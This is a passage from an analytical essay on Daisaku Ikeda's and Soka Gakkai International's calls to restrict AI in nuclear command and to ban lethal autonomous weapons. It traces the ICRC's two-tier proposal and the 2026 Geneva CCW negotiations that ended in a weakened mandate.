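Even so, this is a stronger case for human restraint than the night march outside Leningrad. An officer who doubts a warning needs only some scepticism about the equipment, not sympathy for the enemy. If the warning is false, holding back does his own side no harm and may save millions of people. Zając's objection to battlefield mercy, that the spared enemy may go on to kill one's comrades, hardly applies.

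Finally, Ikeda warned that if states kept pursuing faster weapons, leaders would face dilemmas like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with much less opportunity to weigh their options. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had thirteen days to deliberate during that crisis.

The example of the Cuban missile crisis doesn't quite fit. Missiles could already cross the world in about half an hour in 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days because neither of them launched, and faster machines would not have taken that time away. Speed mainly shortens the time for checking a warning. It could shorten a whole crisis if each side feared losing its forces before it could react, which is presumably what Ikeda had in mind when he described the pressure of being overtaken by an adversary. But quicker analysis of radar data could also give a president a few extra minutes to think.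 Ikeda concluded that AI in nuclear weapons "can only encourage their preemptive use", although his reasons show only that it could.

Ikeda thought it unlikely that any state would soon let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. He was concerned about the systems that inform the person who decides, so a rule requiring human authorisation for every launch would leave most of his concern unaddressed. A president could have complete control over the decision and still act on a false report. A ban on AI in these systems would also be difficult to draft, because early-warning systems have depended on computers for decades and Ikeda did not say at what point a program becomes AI or which tasks he would exclude it from.

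### What became of the treaty call

In his later proposals, Ikeda never again argued at length for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2020 he mentioned these weapons once, as a main topic of a conference held in Berlin in March 2019. He was more interested in a declaration made there by the German, Dutch and Swedish foreign ministers on the need for a shared understanding of how new technology might change war.

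Ikeda's 2021 proposal mentions lethal autonomous weapons in half a sentence. The UN had marked its seventy-fifth anniversary by surveying more than a million people, and its report listed ten priorities for the future. One combined support for the TPNW with a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Ikeda cited it as evidence of growing public support for ending the nuclear era. He made no request about AI in nuclear systems that year. He wanted the NPT conference, which the pandemic had delayed, to produce pledges not to use nuclear weapons and not to develop new ones before 2025.

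The 2022 proposal does not mention autonomous weapons, although the talks in Geneva were still going on. Ikeda gave no reason for dropping the subject. Other topics may have displaced it, since the pandemic takes up much of the 2021 and 2022 proposals and the TPNW had entered into force four days before he published the 2021 one. He may also have felt that he had already made his request and left the rest to SGI's representatives.

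*Transforming Human History* (Ikeda, 2022) returned to AI in nuclear systems, but only in one sentence. Ikeda proposed a high-level meeting in Hiroshima alongside the G7 summit that Japan would host in 2023, open to leaders from outside the G7 and intended mainly to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in security policy. He wanted the participants to discuss prohibiting both cyberattacks on nuclear systems and the use of AI in operating them, and referred readers to his 2020 proposal for the reasons.

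By then he was less confident that individuals could be relied on to prevent nuclear war. He cited Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, who said that the world had avoided another use of nuclear weapons through good luck and through individuals who stopped incidents from escalating. Ikeda concluded that the world could no longer safely rely on either. In 2020 he had cited such individuals in his argument against AI.

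Keeping AI out of nuclear command is compatible with abolishing nuclear weapons if it is a stopgap. It preserves a safeguard that has worked so far, but that safeguard depends on the right officer being on duty and will eventually fail. Ikeda's remedy was abolition. Strict human control would answer most of his ethical objection to autonomous weapons, but it could not answer his objection to nuclear weapons.

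### Hiroshima and afterwards

The 2022 proposal was the last in the annual series, and Ikeda died in November 2023. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks after he published the proposal, and his remaining appeals were shorter and dealt with the war. The list of his nuclear writings kept by Soka University of America includes a statement to the NPT review conference in July 2022 and two other statements from January and April 2023. In all three he called for pledges of No First Use, meaning that a state would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In January he also urged Russia, Ukraine and other major countries to meet under UN auspices and agree to stop fighting, as amerinews.tv (2023) reported. In *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima Summit, the Ukraine Crisis*, published in April, Ikeda (2023) asked the G7 leaders to take the lead on No First Use. None of these appeals was about AI.

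Ikeda had placed his hopes in two meetings, but neither produced what he wanted on AI. The delayed NPT conference met in August 2022 and ended without agreement on a final document. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders issued their first joint statement on nuclear disarmament, as Kimball noted in *G-7 Leaders Confront Human Cost of Nuclear War*. They condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric and committed to a world without nuclear weapons "with undiminished security for all" (G7, 2023), but did not promise No First Use or any limit on AI in nuclear systems.

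Governments have since approached the question mainly through political statements. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it covered only that decision, which Ikeda had not expected anyone to hand to a machine soon. It left both countries free to use AI in the early-warning and communications systems that had worried him in 2020.

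## Reception, SGI's 2026 statement and the Geneva talks

After April 2019 Ikeda hardly mentioned autonomous weapons, so the success of his call for a treaty depended on others. He was best placed to influence Japan's government, since Komeito, the party he had founded, governed with the Liberal Democratic Party until October 2025. He had also singled out Japan as a state that could help bring about a ban.

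Japan's policy did not change that year. In September 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that Japan still had "no plans" to acquire such weapons and stressed meaningful human control. But Japan did not support negotiating a treaty and had not joined the 29 states then calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch urged Japan to take the lead and pointed out that it had supported the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, the precedents Ikeda had praised. Japan later voted for General Assembly resolutions expressing concern about autonomous weapons, but those votes did not commit it to a treaty.

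Some of the publicity for Ikeda's call came from SGI's partners. In April 2019, IDN-InDepthNews published an interview in which Ikeda replied to objections. IDN belongs to the International Press Syndicate, which ran a joint media project with SGI on nuclear disarmament, so the interview is good evidence of Ikeda's views but not of outside interest in his call.

### SGI's campaigning

SGI pursued the idea mostly with other religious groups and through Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it had joined in 2018. In February 2021 it published an interfaith appeal with the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California, a Catholic peace group. SGI's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) lists 38 organisations that had endorsed it by that July, including SGI. Most were Christian, and many were local or national groups in the United States and Mexico.

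The signatories called for "an urgent and firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons, close to what Ikeda had asked for. They also mentioned policing, which he had not. His argument about soldiers who share a danger and may later be reconciled does not fit police work very well. The signatories relied instead on the dignity of every person, which applies equally to suspects and soldiers.

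SGI also promoted and screened *Immoral Code*, a documentary about the ethics of these weapons, and supported the exhibition "Automated by Design". The creative studio Identity 2.0 made the exhibition for Stop Killer Robots, and Amnesty International also supported it. The exhibition opened near UN headquarters on 13 October 2023, while the First Committee was meeting, and organisers showed it again at an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024.

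Autonomous weapons remained a secondary cause for SGI, as they had been for Ikeda. According to SGI's *Report on Disarmament Education Activities*, just over 60 people attended the New York launch, while some 70,000 attended a youth festival on nuclear disarmament and the climate crisis that SGI's young members helped to organise in Tokyo in March 2024. A launch for diplomats and a stadium event have different purposes, but most of the report also concerns nuclear weapons.

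In 2025 the UN Secretary-General collected views on military AI in general. SGI's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* covers accountability, speed, bias and proliferation. If a system picks the wrong target, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the training data, the algorithm or the circumstances of its use, and so unable to say who was responsible. SGI also warned that forces that react too fast may escalate a crisis they could have defused, much as Ikeda had argued in 2020 about nuclear command. The submission does not mention Ikeda or the ethical disconnect, however, and does not request a treaty.

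The submission contains an idea that became central to SGI's case, "digital dehumanization". SGI defines it as reducing people to data and then using the data for decisions or actions that harm them. The definition is broad enough to connect weapons with border control, housing and health care, but it doesn't explain what makes the practice wrong. Hospitals also turn patients into data, usually to their benefit, so the wrong must lie in the decision that follows or in the failure to look beyond the data before making it.

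### From a total ban to a ban on targeting people

On 23 July 2026 SGI's Global Perspectives Committee, which builds on ideas from Ikeda's proposals, issued a statement on autonomous weapons. It was the committee's third statement on any subject, according to the accompanying press release (SGI, 2026). The committee quotes Ikeda's 2014 warning about machines that kill without remorse and his 2019 passage on the ethical disconnect, and retells part of Weizsäcker's story. It does not quote his request for a treaty banning all lethal autonomous weapons.

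Soka Gakkai International (SGI) calls for international rules on autonomous weapons in general. Above all, it wants these rules to completely ban weapons built to find and attack people. Although the committee says that SGI has consistently advocated both prohibition and regulation, this request is narrower than Ikeda's.

SGI acknowledges that it took the demand from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC (2026) describes a "two-tier" approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. They would prohibit weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For all others, the ICRC (2026) wants limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use.

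| Weapon | Ikeda's request, 2019 | ICRC's two tiers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for people and attacks them | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them | Banned | Legal within limits on time, place and scale |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Unclear, because Ikeda did not define the weapons | Legal within limits |
| Weapon whose effects its user cannot predict | Banned | Banned, whatever its target |

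The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people mainly because the law protects many of the people on a battlefield. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. Soldiers may not attack civilians or enemies who are wounded or surrendering. A machine would have to recognise these people from sensor data, sometimes from a gesture alone.

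Only some objects are easier to judge. A tank is always a military target, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon detects it. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles.

Its other reasons concern who might use the weapons later. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. These are predictions, but experience with other weapons makes them reasonable. They are less convincing for a device that can only recognise warships.

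The ICRC proposed banning systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people. The Mine Ban Treaty uses almost the same words to define an anti-personnel mine, and it does not ban anti-vehicle mines. Ikeda cited the treaty as one of his models, but it is a better precedent for the ICRC's proposed ban than for his.

Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit anti-personnel systems. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls them a critical ethical and legal issue that states have not addressed. The coalition worries that the Geneva talks have become so focused on compliance with existing law that governments may lose sight of why human control matters.

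A ban on targeting people would address only part of Ikeda's objection, because it would not protect the crews of tanks. But it would give governments a clearer rule and let navies keep their missile defences. SGI's committee does not entirely accept this compromise, because it also says that decisions about attacks "must never be left solely to machines". Taken literally, that would rule out a gun that fires by itself at a missile, unless the officer who switched it on counts as having made the decision.

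### SGI's new arguments

SGI has since added an argument about bias that Ikeda did not make in 2019. The committee warns that algorithms may reproduce and amplify ethnic and racial prejudices, so that a weapon could attack people because it associates their group with future violence. This supports the ban on targeting people better than it supports a total ban, since ethnicity is irrelevant to identifying warships. The problem is also partly technical, so engineers might reduce it with better data, and human soldiers have prejudices too. But a fault in widely used software would recur wherever an army used it, beyond the one unit that a prejudiced soldier affects.

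JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that anti-personnel systems reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection would apply even to a system that never misidentified anyone. It is a modern version of Sparrow's argument about respect, and long-range artillery raises the same difficulty for both.

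SGI gives a new reply to the claim that precise weapons would save civilians. The committee asks governments whether they would accept such weapons being used against their own people, and quotes a 2015 passage in which Ikeda said that people excuse violence against others that they would never accept against themselves. The question is a good test of fairness but a weak reply to the precision argument, because a government that expected to be attacked might well prefer that its enemy use the more accurate weapon. The committee needs to show that the weapons would be inaccurate, or that states would use them more often.

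It also overstates the danger when it says that autonomous weapons would take the power to end wars away from humans. Leaders could still agree to a ceasefire and stop launching the machines. The more plausible worry is that they would feel less pressure to end a war if few of their own soldiers were dying.

The committee tells a Buddhist parable about an "age of armaments" instead of the story of the murderer Angulimāla. In the parable, people attack everyone they meet as hunters attack deer. Some refuse, saying, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you", and when the survivors find one another they rejoice as if they were family. Their promise resembles the unspoken agreement between the two columns outside Leningrad but, unlike that agreement, it spreads until it restores peace.

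### Weapons already in use

Ikeda wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet deployed these weapons. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was telling governments that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, is more cautious, citing activists who said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out.

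AI-assisted weapons are more common. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Many of these are not fully autonomous. On some drones, for instance, a person chooses the target and software steers the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. Other programs analyse intelligence and suggest targets for officers to approve. These programs raise the problem Ikeda saw in nuclear command, where a person makes the final decision but depends on a machine for the facts.

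The difference between the two kinds can be small in practice. A drone that can follow a chosen tank without a radio link may need only new software to choose the tank itself. Ikeda's best precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, came before any army had fielded them, so it is becoming less relevant. If he and Rotblat were right that states find reasons to keep the weapons they already have, the delay has also made a ban harder to achieve.

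### The road to the 2026 conference

At the CCW's expert meeting in August 2019, Russia said that discussing the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons was "premature" until somebody produced them, Human Rights Watch reported. Russia and the United States also rejected any mention of "human control" in the meeting's report. The talks continued without a negotiating mandate, and in 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". This allowed the experts to draft rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

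In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument. By March 2026, the number had risen to 70. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported such an instrument in some form. This count is higher because a government can want a treaty without accepting a particular draft or agreeing to start negotiations.

The draft was a compromise. The ICRC wanted to keep the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, along with its provisions on human judgement and control. But the text contained no ban on targeting people, and states had removed an earlier provision that restricted attacks to objects military by nature. Because of these omissions, SGI's main request was already at risk of failing when the committee published it. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

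In October 2026, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that they wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in Geneva during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The 50 included France and Germany, which had promoted a political declaration in 2018.

Supporters of new law argue that autonomous weapons raise problems that existing rules were not written to solve. The United States largely prefers that each state set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Such controls may be strict, but rivals would have to trust each government's account of them. The American position is stronger where a treaty would only restate existing law than on the ban on targeting people, which would add to it.

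Russia has also long maintained that existing law is enough. The Associated Press attributes Russian and US resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop the weapons. Israel also opposes binding rules.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, while a proposal with a 2028 deadline had broader support. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so this majority could not overrule any party that objected.

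*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He describes how the two countries weakened the text by proposing alternatives to its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday night the majority made repeated concessions. It gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding addition to the convention, and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

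At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, in which case no wording that meant negotiations could have succeeded that night.

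At the conference, which ended on 21 November, states agreed to develop an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's judgement that the result "may not carry any legal obligations". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief whom Ikeda had quoted in 2022, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, called it a "damp squib".

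A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the work ended in a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva mandate does not specify any type of instrument, and it allows any state to block one.

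Stop Killer Robots had already pointed to another route inside the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65, and by August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft. Some of them might still hesitate to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Under the same article, states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which opponents could read as again requiring consensus to adopt the final text.
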